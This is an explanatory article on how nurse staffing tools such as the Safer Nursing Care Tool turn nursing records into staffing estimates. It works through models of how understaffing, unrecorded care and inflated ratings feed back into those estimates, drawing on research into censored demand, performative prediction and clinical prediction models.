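# AI estimates of nursing need built from the records of the nurses they allocate

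## How nursing records become a staffing number

Nurse staffing tools estimate how many nurses a hospital ward needs. A 1982 review for the British health department found over 400 of them, according to *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020). Most of the tools that look at individual patients work in roughly the same way. They give each patient a score that stands for an amount of nursing time, then add up those amounts to get the ward's requirement. The information behind the scores comes largely from the ward's own nurses, who either rate their patients for this purpose or chart in the electronic health record, from which software computes a score. Hospitals then use the result to help decide how many of those nurses the ward will have.

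In England, NICE, which writes guidance for the National Health Service, tells hospitals to start from the nursing needs of individual patients and says that no single nurse-to-patient ratio is suitable. Most English hospitals measure those needs with the Safer Nursing Care Tool (SNCT), alongside senior nurses' judgement, according to *Quality Indicators Linked to Nurse Staffing* (2026), a research briefing. The SNCT is a patient classification system, a tool that sorts or scores patients by need and converts the result into nursing time or staff numbers. Nurses often call what it measures "acuity". The word strictly means how ill or unstable a patient is, but people use it loosely for the work a patient requires.

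### One ward, one morning

At the start of a day shift on a medical ward with 20 patients, for example, the nurse in charge assigns each patient a level based on how ill they are and how much help they need. The nurse then enters the number of patients at each level into the hospital's rostering software, such as Allocate's SafeCare. The software converts these counts into hours of care and shows the total beside the hours on the roster. If the roster falls short, a senior nurse may send someone from another ward, book a temporary nurse, or decide that the ward must manage with the staff it has.

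In the four hospitals that Griffiths, Saville and colleagues studied for a year in *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (2020), shift leaders entered the counts at least twice a day. The rate at one English trust is three times a day, according to a notice to staff, CHFT's *Changes to Safecare categories to match SNCT from Monday 1 April 2024* (2024). Meredith estimates in *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (2025) that rating a 30-bed ward that often could take a senior nurse up to half an hour a day, plus time to type in the ratings. That burden is one reason hospitals would like software to do the job.

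Suppose one of the 20 patients is a man who cannot stand without help and who needed to get to the toilet four times during the shift. Nurses took him three times. The fourth time, they were all busy with other patients and nobody took him. Only two of the three trips are in his chart, because the nurse who took him the third time went straight to the next patient and forgot to write it down.

His *need* was four. Need is the nursing care a patient requires for an acceptable standard, whether or not anyone gives it. The *care given* was three, and it cannot exceed what the staff present can do. The *care recorded* was two, which is the part of the care given, or of the patient's condition, that gets written down. Someone reading only the chart would think he needed help twice. We know his need was four only because the example is invented, since nobody can observe need directly on a real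 ward.

*If it is not recorded, it has not been done!* (De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues, 2010) takes its title from a nurses' saying that equates the care recorded with the care given. The study compared observed care with the nursing records of an Italian hospital. Even diligent record-keeping would miss some nursing work. *Tools for nurse staffing decisions* (2023) points to work that an observer cannot see, such as critical thinking.

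Records can also omit the patient's condition. Hansen and Fossum (2016) cite a Swedish study of 413 electronic records at a university hospital, where the records showed pressure ulcers in 14.3% of patients and skin examinations of the same patients found them in 33.3%. A tool that draws on the patient's condition has a better starting point than one that counts care, but it still depends on someone having examined the patient and recorded the findings.

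### What each kind of tool takes in

A shortage of nurses affects records of care differently from records of patients' condition. Nurses deliver less care when there are too few of them, so a count of washes, turns and observations can fall on the shift when the ward was most short-staffed. A patient who needs two helpers to turn over still needs two when only one is on duty. But a busy nurse may assess the patient late or hurriedly, and neglect can make the patient worse, which raises the condition scores the following week. It therefore helps to know who enters each record a tool uses, and whether it describes care or condition.

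**Patient levels.** A nurse matches each patient to one of a few descriptions. The Shelford Group's *Safer Nursing Care Tool Implementation Resource Pack* (2017), whose text dates from May 2013, has five levels for the SNCT. (The Shelford Group is an association of large English teaching hospitals, and it owns the tool.)

- Level 0: ordinary ward care meets the patient's needs.
- Level 1a: the patient is acutely ill or unstable and more likely to deteriorate.
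- Level 1b: the patient is stable but depends on nurses for most or all daily activities.
- Level 2: one organ system is failing or at risk, as in a patient who needs a breathing mask for acute respiratory failure.
- Level 3: the patient needs advanced breathing support or support for several organs.

The levels mainly describe a patient's condition, but some of the examples describe care delivered. Level 1a covers patients on an "increased level of observations", and level 1b covers those with a wound that takes more than an hour to dress. An early warning score past its trigger point also indicates level 1a, but the score is calculated from vital signs, so it can pass the trigger only if someone has measured them. Under the pack's instructions, nurses score the highest level the patient reached in the previous 24 hours and never forecast, so a deterioration that nobody noticed does not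 count.

With **scored indicators**, the nurse rates several areas of care and the tool adds up the points. In the Oulu Patient Classification, part of a Nordic staffing system named RAFAELA, hospital nurses score six areas once a day from 1 (the patient more or less manages alone) to 4 (continuous or very complex need), for a total of 6 to 24. A Brazilian hospital in *Comparison of patient classification systems for dimensioning nursing staff* uses the Perroca instrument, which has nine areas and a total of 9 to 36. Such scales are worded in terms of need, but Flo, Landmark and colleagues (2018), in *Using a new interrater reliability method*, define the nursing intensity that the Oulu instrument measures partly by how much care, help and support a patient "has received". Care needed and care received are much the same on a well-staffed ward, but on a short-staffed one a nurse could honestly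 score the man in the example by either and get different results.

In the usual timed-task system, such as the American GRASP, a nurse writes a care plan for each new patient, and the tool adds up standard times for the tasks to get the nursing time required. The SIIPS score, described in *Revision of hospital work organization using nurse and healthcare assistant workload indicators*, is based on 278 nursing tasks grouped under basic, technical and relational care. A patient gets 1, 4, 10 or 20 points under each heading, and each point counts as 8 minutes 20 seconds, so a day's care can total from 25 to 500 minutes. If the nurse ticks off tasks at the end of the shift instead of planning them in advance, the total reflects the care recorded rather than a judgement of need.

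Some systems score patients from the electronic record, without anyone having to rate them. Nurses chart vital signs, dressings and medicines as usual, doctors write orders, and software gives each item a number of points chosen by experts. Because the score is largely a count of recorded care, it misses care that nurses didn't give or didn't record. Orders are a partial exception, since an order for two-hourly observations stays in the record even if no nurse had time to carry it out.

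**Learned models** can also run on data the hospital already holds, but their weights are fitted to past data instead of set by experts. The fitting requires a label, the value the model is trained to reproduce, which matters at least as much as the inputs and is easier to overlook. Meredith fitted a model to three years of data from one English hospital. The inputs were ward averages of variables such as age, diagnoses, transfers and the first early warning score after admission, which depend on the patient and hardly at all on what nurses did. The label was the staffing calculated from the SNCT levels nurses had entered. Meredith notes that other researchers have built models of the staffing wards actually had. A model trained on that label reproduces past supply, even if its inputs describe the patient's condition.

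### From levels to posts to hours

The SNCT gives each level a multiplier, which is a staffing weight measured in whole-time equivalents (WTE). One WTE is one full-time post, or part-time posts that add up to one. The multiplier has to be larger than the number of nurses at the bedside because a ward runs every day of the week and nurses take leave and fall ill.

The Scottish multiplier for a patient who needs one nurse at all times shows how hours of care are converted into posts. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Staffing level tool methodologies and multipliers* (2026) starts from 26 hours a day: 24 of care, one of paid breaks and one of handover. That is 182 hours a week, or 5.06 posts at 36 hours each. Adding 22.5% for absence gives the published multiplier of 6.19. The multipliers for patients who share nurses are based on observers' timings of care, so they are averages of the care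 given on the observed wards.

The current SNCT multipliers are available under licence. The Shelford Group's *Safer Nursing Care Tool* page lists the adult ward version as updated in 2026 and all earlier versions as no longer valid. The multipliers printed in the 2013 pack are good enough to show the arithmetic.

The patient mix in this example comes from South Tees Hospitals, a trust in the north-east of England. Garcia and McKeown (2026), in *Safer Staffing Bi-Annual Establishment Review*, report that in September 2025 its nurses placed 15% of patients at level 0, 22% at 1a, 55% at 1b and 3% at level 2. Another 4% were at level 1c, which is for one-to-one care. The 2013 version had no 1c and listed patients under constant supervision at 1b. Scaling the trust's percentages to 20 patients and rounding gives the following ward.

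| Level | Patients | Multiplier (2013) | Posts (WTE) | Hours per patient day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 4.3 |
| 1a | 4 | 1.39 | 5.56 | 6.1 |
| 1b | 12 | 1.72 | 20.64 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 8.7 |
| Whole ward | 20 | | 31.14 | 6.8 |

The ward should employ about 31 full-time nursing staff, counting registered nurses and assistants together. How many of each to employ is a separate decision. The multipliers already include 22% for leave and other absence, and some time for the ward sister's management work.

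The last column converts the posts back to hours, by the method Griffiths and colleagues used in the four hospitals. Dividing 31.14 by 1.22 removes the absence allowance and leaves the equivalent of 25.5 full-time staff at work. At 37.5 hours a week each, they supply 957 hours a week, or 137 a day. Dividing the day's nursing hours by the number of patients, 137 by 20, gives 6.8 hours per patient day. The same unit measures both the hours a ward needs, as here, and the hours it actually had, which hospitals publish. King's College Hospital's *Safer staffing levels* (2026) gives an actual figure of 10.1 for February 2026 across all the hospital's inpatient wards. If the 20-bed ward had 125 hours a day on its roster, it would have 6.25 hours per patient day, about 0.6 less than it needs.

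If the nurse in charge moves one patient from level 0 to level 1b, the ward's requirement goes up by 0.73 of a post, or 3.2 hours a day. One nurse might think this patient needs some help with washing and dressing, while another thinks the patient needs help with most things.

### Permanent staff and today's staff

The 31 posts relate to the *establishment*, the number of people the hospital employs for the ward, while the 137 hours relate to *deployment*, meaning who works where on a given shift. The SNCT began as a tool for setting the establishment, and hospitals later started using it for deployment.

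To set an establishment, a hospital rates its patients over a sample of days and works from the average. The 2013 pack called for ratings at three in the afternoon on at least 20 weekdays, twice a year, by no more than three senior nurses per ward. South Tees now collects ratings for at least 30 consecutive days, two or three times a year. Its raters have to pass an assessment first, and matrons check their work. In Scotland, the recommended minimum is two weeks once a year, according to Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Adult Inpatient Staffing Level Tool user guide* (2026).

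The tool's number then goes into a budget discussion, where it can be overruled. For the wards in the South Tees review, the SNCT estimate in September 2025 was 1,644 posts. Senior nurses judged that 1,422 were needed, the budget funded 1,346, and the trust had 1,353 in post. An earlier review had included a request for more staff on the digestive and general surgery wards, but the approved budget was well below the request. Sometimes the nurses reject the tool's figure as too low. The SNCT estimate for the coronary care unit was 21.8 registered nurse posts, against a budget of 34.9. The head of nursing replied that the unit's nurses also attend cardiac arrests and other emergencies elsewhere, which the levels recorded for the unit's own patients do not include.

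Deployment is quicker than setting the establishment, and the number of nurses available on a given morning is nearly fixed. Unless the hospital can find temporary staff, a nurse sent to one ward comes from another. A mistaken rating affects someone for a few hours, and the next rating may correct it. A mistake in the establishment lasts at least until the next review and affects every roster in between.

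### The loop, and who is inside it

The number of nurses on a ward limits the care they can give and the time they have to record it. Their records go into the estimate of need, which helps determine how many nurses the ward has next time. Nurses on an understaffed ward may therefore record less care, making the ward appear to need fewer nurses and keeping it understaffed. Other pressures may raise the estimate. Patients who go without care may get sicker and score higher, and nurses who know that rating patients at a higher level of need brings help have a reason to do so. A formal model is needed to determine which pressure is stronger and whether the records alone could show it.

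The estimate is used to divide nurses' hours between wards and shifts, so nurses on a ward that scores too low have a harder day. Dividing the hours also rations patients' care. A patient who misses his fourth trip to the toilet one morning has no say in the level of need a nurse assigns him, and a record of completed care leaves out the missed trip.

A *reference standard* is the measure that people treat as the truth when they test or calibrate a tool. Nobody observes need, so every reference standard for a staffing tool is a stand-in. Griffiths and colleagues found no gold standard when they tested the SNCT, so they asked shift leaders whether there had been enough nursing staff to provide quality care. RAFAELA has a similar measure built in. *Nurses' Experiences of Nonpatient Factors That Affect Nursing Workload* explains that, over four to six weeks, every nurse rates at the end of each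 shift whether staffing was sufficient for the patients' needs, on a scale from −3 to +3 where zero is optimal. Meredith's learned model was trained and tested on nurses' SNCT ratings, so a close match means that the model reproduces those ratings. If staff shortages had pushed the ratings up or down, the model would have learned the same error, and the test could not have revealed it.

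## What theory says records can reveal about need

A small model of one ward is enough to show what a hospital can learn from its nursing records. The ward's patients need *N* nursing hours per patient day, and its roster supplies *S*. The care given cannot exceed *S*, and the model assumes that it does not exceed *N* either, so it is the smaller of the two. Nurses record a fraction *c* of that care. They may also round up, by ticking a task they half finished or rating a patient a level too high, and an inflation factor *u* stands for all of that. So:

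care recorded = *c* × *u* × min(*N*, *S*)

The hospital then staffs the following period at exactly the recorded figure, and the next round begins. One round could be the six months between two establishment reviews.

On a short-staffed ward, *S* is smaller than *N*, and the care recorded is *c* × *u* × *S*, which does not depend on *N*. A ward that needs 8 hours and has 7 therefore produces the same record as a ward that needs 12 and has 7. Five years of such records show no more about *N* than one month does, because *N* does not affect the record in any month.

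The table follows a ward that needs 8 hours per patient day and starts with 7.

| Round | Complete, honest records (*c* = 1, *u* = 1) | 2% of care unrecorded (*c* = 0.98, *u* = 1) | 2% unrecorded, 5% inflation (*c* = 0.98, *u* = 1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.86 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 6.59 | 7.63 |
| 5 | 7.00 | 6.33 | 8.08 |
| 6 | 7.00 | 6.20 | 8.23 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 5.72 | 8.23 |

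With complete and honest records, staffing stays at 7 hours, and the missing hour of care never appears in the data. If nurses leave out 2% of what they do, staffing falls by 2% a round, and after ten rounds the ward is 2.3 hours short instead of one. If the records are also inflated by 5%, *c* × *u* is 1.029, so staffing grows by 2.9% a round and passes 8 hours in the fifth. From then on, the care given stays at 8 hours however many nurses come, and the record settles at 8 × 1.029, or about 8.2.

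Nurses who exaggerate end up with almost the right number of colleagues, and honest nurses with far too few. The estimate drifts down if *c* × *u* is below 1 and up if it is above 1, and this product depends on how nurses behave. A hospital that sees its estimate fall by 2% can't tell from the records whether the cause is this drift or patients needing 2% less care. Measuring *c* and *u* requires evidence from outside the records, for example from watching nurses work and comparing what they did with what they charted, or from having someone with no stake in the result rate the same patients.

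### Where the model is too harsh

Few hospitals follow their records this closely, and most tools use more than a count of care. Suppose 30% of a ward's score comes from facts about the patients' condition, which nurses record correctly however busy they are. The other 70% is a count of care, with 2% missing and no inflation. Next round's staffing is then 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0.98 × *S*. Starting from 7 hours, the ward climbs and settles at 7.64. It would settle at 6.78 if only 10% of the score came from condition, and at 7.84 if 50% did. Even a small share stops the spiral, though the ward stays somewhat short. With complete charting, it would reach the full 8 hours. The weak assumption is that busy nurses still assess their patients fully.

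Fixed weights also slow the loop shown in the table. The SNCT multiplier for a level 1b patient does not change because one ward was short of staff for a winter. If the wards that supplied the original timings were short of staff, the multiplier is too low, but the error stays the same size until someone recalibrates the tool. A learned model that a hospital refits every year to the previous year's staffing is much closer to that loop.

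People can also overrule the figure, as the South Tees trust did in its budget. If managers move staffing only a quarter of the way towards each new figure, the ward that leaves 2% unrecorded has 6.66 hours after ten rounds instead of 5.72. This caution delays the decline but does not reverse it. An override can reverse it if it comes from someone who knows something missing from the record, such as a ward sister who saw patients waiting.

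The model is too lenient in one respect, because it treats need as constant when need varies from day to day. A ward might need 6 hours of nursing on quiet days and 10 on busy ones, equally often, for an average of 8. If it has 7 hours available every day, nurses give 6 hours on quiet days and 7 on busy ones, an average of 6.5. If the hospital then staffs to that average, the next average is 6.25. Repeating this moves staffing towards 6, the need on a quiet day, even when the records are complete and honest.

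The same variation in staffing could help a hospital estimate need, because records from a busy day with 11 hours on the roster would show the full 10 hours needed. The hospital could use only its well-staffed shifts for the estimate, but it would have to consider why they were well staffed. Some had extra nurses because a manager had noticed very sick patients, and others had enough nurses only because few patients needed much care.

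### Censored demand

Shops have the same problem, which operations researchers have studied for decades as *censored demand*. A newsagent who orders 70 papers and sells all 70 knows that at least 70 people wanted one, but not whether the number was 71 or 200. Sales are the smaller of demand and stock, just as care given is the smaller of need and staffing.

Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated how badly a seller can do when using a fixed set of such sales data to choose one order quantity. They measured this by *regret*, the seller's expected extra cost compared with someone who knows the pattern of demand, and took the least favourable pattern. If past stock was always below the highest possible demand, more data of the same kind cannot bring this worst-case regret to zero, because demand patterns that differ only above the stock level produce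 identical sales. With the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard statistical correction, improvement levelled off after a few tens of observations.

Out of 50 observations, replacing one with a day on which the seller had deliberately ordered enough to see all the demand cut the worst-case regret by about 23.5%. Five such days cut it by about 61%. These percentages won't carry over to hospitals, because the analysis treats each day's demand as an independent draw, whereas most of a ward's patients on Tuesday were there on Monday. But a hospital would probably learn more about what a ward needs from a few generously staffed weeks than from several more years of ordinary records.

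The Kaplan–Meier correction uses a marker for each day on which stock ran out. A shopkeeper can see an empty shelf, but most nursing records have no such marker. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) finds that not seeing lost sales costs about ten times as much as short-sighted ordering, and advises managers to focus on measuring lost sales. On a ward, that would mean recording missed care.

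Airlines have experienced the downward version of the loop. An airline holds back some seats for late customers who will pay a high fare, and it used to decide how many by looking at past high-fare sales. But some of those customers buy a cheap ticket if one is available. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) shows that if the forecast ignores this, high-fare sales come in low, so the airline protects fewer seats and sells more cheap tickets, which lowers high-fare sales again. The customers who switch are like the unrecorded 2%, since each round misses some real demand and the forecaster mistakes this for a lack of interest.

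A hospital with a fixed number of nurses has a further problem, because it can add nurses to one ward only by taking them from another. In the closest study, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign (2017) modelled a city that sends police officers where its records show the most crime. Officers find crime where they are sent, which adds to the records there, so the system keeps sending them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are. Including reports from residents, which do not depend on where officers are, weakened the effect but did not remove it.

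The ward model gives a milder result. Two wards of equal size each need 8 hours per patient day, and the hospital can give them an average of 7. Nurses record 98% of their care on one ward and 96% on the other, and the hospital divides the hours in proportion to the records. After ten rounds, the ward with fuller charts has 7.7 hours and the other has 6.3. The split eventually settles at about 8.2 and 5.8, because once a ward has all the hours it needs, its nurses have no more care to record. That ward then has about 0.2 hours more than it needs, and the other, with identical patients, has about 2.2 hours too few.

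### Predictions that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes later data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues defined a model as *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

The ward that stays at 7 hours in the table is stable in this sense. The hospital predicts 7 and staffs 7, the nurses record 7, and the error is zero. With complete and honest records, any figure up to 8 would be just as stable, including 3. So when an estimate stops changing and fits the data well, the hospital learns only that the loop has reached one of these stable figures.

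The convergence results in *Performative Prediction* require the data to respond only weakly to the model. A short-staffed ward's records respond almost one for one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with strong responses by splitting the outcome into two parts:

outcome = α × stable signal + β × prediction

The *stable signal* is something the model cannot influence. Hardt's example is a video site, where watch time depends partly on how good the video is and partly on how prominently the site displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. Let α be the weight of the stable signal in the outcome and β the weight of the prediction. If β is between −1 and 1, retraining converges to the stable signal multiplied by α/(1 − β), even if the signal is weak. If β is larger, a penalty on large predictions still makes retraining converge to some multiple of the signal.

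All of this requires α to be above zero. On a short-staffed ward that the hospital scores only on recorded care, α is zero and β is *c* × *u*, so there is no signal for retraining to recover. On the ward where patients' condition makes up 30% of the score, α is 0.3 and β is 0.7 × 0.98, or 0.686. Hardt's formula then gives 8 × 0.3/0.314, which is the 7.64 hours found above.

Hardt also shows how to separate the two parts of the outcome after only two rounds of retraining. On the same ward, staffing goes from 7 to 7.202 and then to 7.341. The second step is 0.686 times the first, which gives β. Subtracting 0.686 × 7 from 7.202 leaves 2.4 for the stable part, which could be 30% of 8, 24% of 10 or 32% of 7.5. The hospital still cannot tell what the ward needs unless it knows how much of its score reflects condition, and that isn't in the data either. The method also assumes that neither need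 nor nurses' habits change between rounds. Hardt shows that if they change, the ratio of the two steps no longer isolates β.

Errors in the absolute level can also distort how a hospital shares out the nurses it has. If β were the same everywhere, each ward's figure would be off by the same factor and the shares would be right. But charting habits differ between wards, and Hardt's analysis allows β to differ too, in which case each ward has its own factor. Suppose a second ward also needs 8 hours and also takes 30% of its score from condition, but its nurses record only 90% of their care. Its estimate settles at 6.5 hours, against 7.6 for the first.

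### Nurses who know the formula

Nurses can choose the inflation factor *u*, unlike the other quantities. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes the data shift smoothly in response to a model. *Strategic classification* starts from what people want and how hard it is for them to get it.

*Strategic Classification* (2015), an earlier paper by Hardt and colleagues, sets out a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a rule for sorting people, and the Contestant, knowing the rule, can change the features the Jury will look at. In the standard form, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) summarises, the Contestant weighs the benefit of a better classification against the cost of the change. The Jury foresees this and picks the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has made their changes. For instance, if every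 applicant can easily add five points to a score, the Jury might raise the pass mark by five.

A nurse in charge can gain about three more hours of nursing a day by rating one patient higher. This takes a few seconds of typing, but the nurse may feel some unease about not being truthful, and a matron may check. A hospital could respond as the Jury does, by subtracting from every ward's ratings the amount it expects nurses to add.

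The theory does not fit a ward very well, for two reasons. First, even when the Jury doesn't know the right answer for everyone, it can design its rule from a few examples with known answers, but a hospital doesn't know any patient's true need. Second, the Jury loses nothing by eliminating manipulation, whereas on a short-staffed ward inflated ratings partly make up for care that nurses could not give or did not record. Without its 5% inflation, the ward in the last column of the table would be the same as the ward in the column before, which ends up 2.3 hours short. Auditing ratings for exaggeration without also looking for missed and unrecorded care can therefore make the estimate worse.

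### Clinical models retrained on records they have altered

The best-known simulations of this loop use models that predict death or organ failure in intensive care, not nurse staffing models. They combine real patient records with invented reactions to the predictions. In these simulations, a prediction changes the treatment, which changes the outcome, and that outcome becomes a label for training the next model.

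Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, ran a simulation using 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that doctors give only palliative care to a patient whom the model expects to die. A patient who would otherwise have lived then dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. The researchers changed the label for each such false alarm from survived to died, then updated the model on the altered data. The false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly expected to die, started at 0.2. When doctors always trusted the model, the rate rose with every update, even though the researchers reset the alarm threshold each time to hold it at 0.2.

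The AUC, one of the most common measures of accuracy, hardly changed throughout this. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking stayed about right while the level of risk drifted. Similarly, a staffing tool could rank 40 wards perfectly and still estimate every ward's need an hour too low.

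Adam and colleagues also varied how the hospital updates its model. Updating on the newest data alone was the worst choice. Refitting on all the data, including data from before the model came into use, slowed the damage, as did having doctors who followed the model only some of the time. The most effective remedy was to exclude from the new data every patient the model had flagged. This is a worst-case analysis, as Adam and colleagues say, because it assumes that the patient died whenever a doctor believed a false alarm.

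The larger study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023), looked at the opposite reaction, in which doctors act on a warning and save the patient. It used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.

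In the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), researchers divided the data into ten periods, trained the model on one, applied it to the next, and retrained it at the end of each. In the mildest scenario, where doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining, before performance roughly stabilised. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk because they had learned from patients who looked very ill and survived, without any information that a warning had saved them.

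One model can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to prevent kidney injury and later built a model to predict death. Using the first model lowered the second's specificity by 8% to 15%, because some of the patients the second learned from had avoided the kidney injury that would have killed them. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Recording which patients had received a prediction that someone acted on, or leaving those patients out, only partly corrected the problem.

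The errors in these two studies run in opposite directions. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-defeating ones. In their example, a model estimates a transplant patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital reserves a form of life support for patients above 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After an update, the model estimates the chance for similar patients at zero. A staffing estimate computed from recorded care is self-fulfilling in the same way. An estimate trained on harm to patients could be self-defeating. A ward that got more nurses because its patients were at risk would have fewer falls and sores, and the next version of the model might allocate it fewer nurses as a result.

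*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) identifies a class of models that harm some patients once a hospital acts on them but still rank patients well. It also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for decisions, because it can only stay calibrated if its use changed nothing. If the same reasoning holds for staffing, the fact that a model fits a ward's data equally well before and after its introduction is little reason to trust it.

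Two other simulations help to judge how large and lasting such errors might be. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a website's recommendations made people 20% more or less likely to click. The retrained model began with no error, then drifted until it overestimated by about 0.2 for one group of users and underestimated by about 0.2 for another, where it levelled off. The error grew only about as large as the influence that caused it, as one would expect when people's own tastes also provide a stable signal.

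Retraining helped in the other study, which had no feedback loop. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) used six years of past data to test a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The model's average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Because this was a simulation, the predictions could not affect whom doctors had admitted. Retraining on new data is sound practice as long as the model has not influenced those data.

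The direction of an error also matters. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated an intensive care unit that sets its staffing from predicted risks, then scaled every prediction up or down by 30%. With risks 30% too low, the average shortage rose from 16.6 to 30.3 on the study's scale, and the shortage on the worst tenth of occasions was at least 59.3 instead of 28.3. With risks 30% too high, the average shortage fell only slightly, to 14.5, while costs rose from 23.4 to 28.9. The researchers imposed the error rather than letting it arise from a loop, so the study doesn't show how likely such an error is. It does suggest that underestimating risk harms patients more than overestimating it by the same amount helps them.

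One remedy for retraining problems is a *hold-out set*, which *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposed and *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) developed. The hospital leaves a random group of patients without a risk score, so that the score cannot affect their treatment, and retrains the model only on their data. However, those patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. Staffing presents a second problem, because a ward whose staffing does not follow the tool may still be short of nurses, and its records would then reveal its need no better than any other ward's. A hold-out ward would have to have plenty of nurses, just as Kumar and Mouchtaki's seller orders more than usual on some days.

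### Separating need from past supply

The best-known case of this error in health care is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. Its makers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care.

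Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to have the model predict a combination of illness and cost, the bias fell by 84%. Cost measures the price of care that patients received, so a model that predicts it well will allocate the least to people who have gone without care. The researchers could demonstrate this because they could compare cost with a second measure, the patients' illnesses.

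The National Health Service has faced the same difficulty for decades in dividing its budget between areas. An area with few hospitals uses little hospital care, and a formula that treated use as need would keep its use low. *Modelling supply and demand influences on the use of health care* (Gravelle, Sutton and colleagues, 2003) starts from the idea that use depends on both demand and supply, and that need is one part of demand. A statistical model that includes supply can then isolate the social and health characteristics that raise demand, and the funding formula uses a selection of them.

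NHS England still works in this way. The hospital part of the formula in its *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence* (2024) estimates need from past use and includes supply variables. NHS England's *Development of the formula for primary care prescribing for 2025/26 allocations* (2025) explains that statisticians include such measures of the availability of services when they fit the model, then set them to the national average for every area when they calculate need. An area therefore loses nothing if it used less care because it had less capacity.

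A hospital could copy the method by fitting recorded care to patients' characteristics and the number of nurses on duty, then calculating each ward's need as if all wards had average staffing. If managers already send more nurses to wards with sicker patients, the model would attribute some of the effect of need to staffing. The method also requires some wards to have enough nurses. If every ward is short, recorded care depends only on staffing, so the correction gives every ward the same figure. National average staffing may itself be too low, which matters more to a hospital deciding how many nurses to employ than to NHS England, which uses the formula to divide a budget.

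## Studies comparing hand-scored tools with each other and with nurses' views

Past shortages on a ward are less likely to distort estimates from hand-scored tools than estimates from counts of recorded care, because the nurse doing the scoring can account for care that patients need but are not getting. Researchers have studied these tools for more than fifty years, but have mostly tested whether nurses use them consistently and whether different tools' scores correlate.

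### Consistent scores and correct scores

*Reliability* is how consistently people use a tool, for example whether two nurses who rate the same patient get the same result. *Agreement between tools* means two tools give the same patients the same number of hours. *Validity* means a tool measures what it is supposed to, which for a staffing tool is nursing need.

A tool can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the nurses on a short-staffed ward have not had time for years to sit with frightened patients, and no longer think of it as part of the job. Any two of them would give a frightened patient the same score, and it would be too low. This is *understaffing bias*, an error in estimated need caused by the ward being short of staff when the data were produced. A reliability test cannot detect it if all the raters share it.

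Most comparisons of tools use *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. It does not show whether one set is consistently higher than the other. If one tool gives three patients 4, 6 and 8 hours and another gives them 6, 9 and 12, the correlation is 1, but the first tool's total is 18 hours of nursing and the second's is 27. The same applies to comparisons between raters. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of a Surgical Neonatal Nursing Workload Tool* reports a correlation of 0.967 between professionals as evidence that an Italian tool is reliable, but a nurse who scored every baby five points higher than a colleague would have a correlation of 1 with that colleague.

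### Five systems, one group of patients

Real systems can differ by more than the two in that example. The scoping review by Griffiths and colleagues cites a 1992 study in which O'Brien-Pallas, Cockerill and Leatt applied five systems to the same 256 patients. Chubbs reports in a thesis on nursing workload that the patients had circulatory diseases and that the ratings covered 2,294 days of care. Raters agreed with each other 91% to 98% of the time, and correlations between the systems reached 0.99, but the average requirement ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours per patient per day across the systems.

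The table converts each average into staff for a full 25-bed ward, using the 37.5-hour week and 22% absence allowance from the SNCT example.

| System | Hours per patient day | Average number of staff on duty | Posts (WTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRN80 | 11.18 | 11.6 | 63.7 |
| PRN76 | 10.79 | 11.2 | 61.4 |
| NISS | 8.46 | 8.8 | 48.2 |
| GRASP | 7.74 | 8.1 | 44.1 |
| Medicus | 6.65 | 6.9 | 37.9 |

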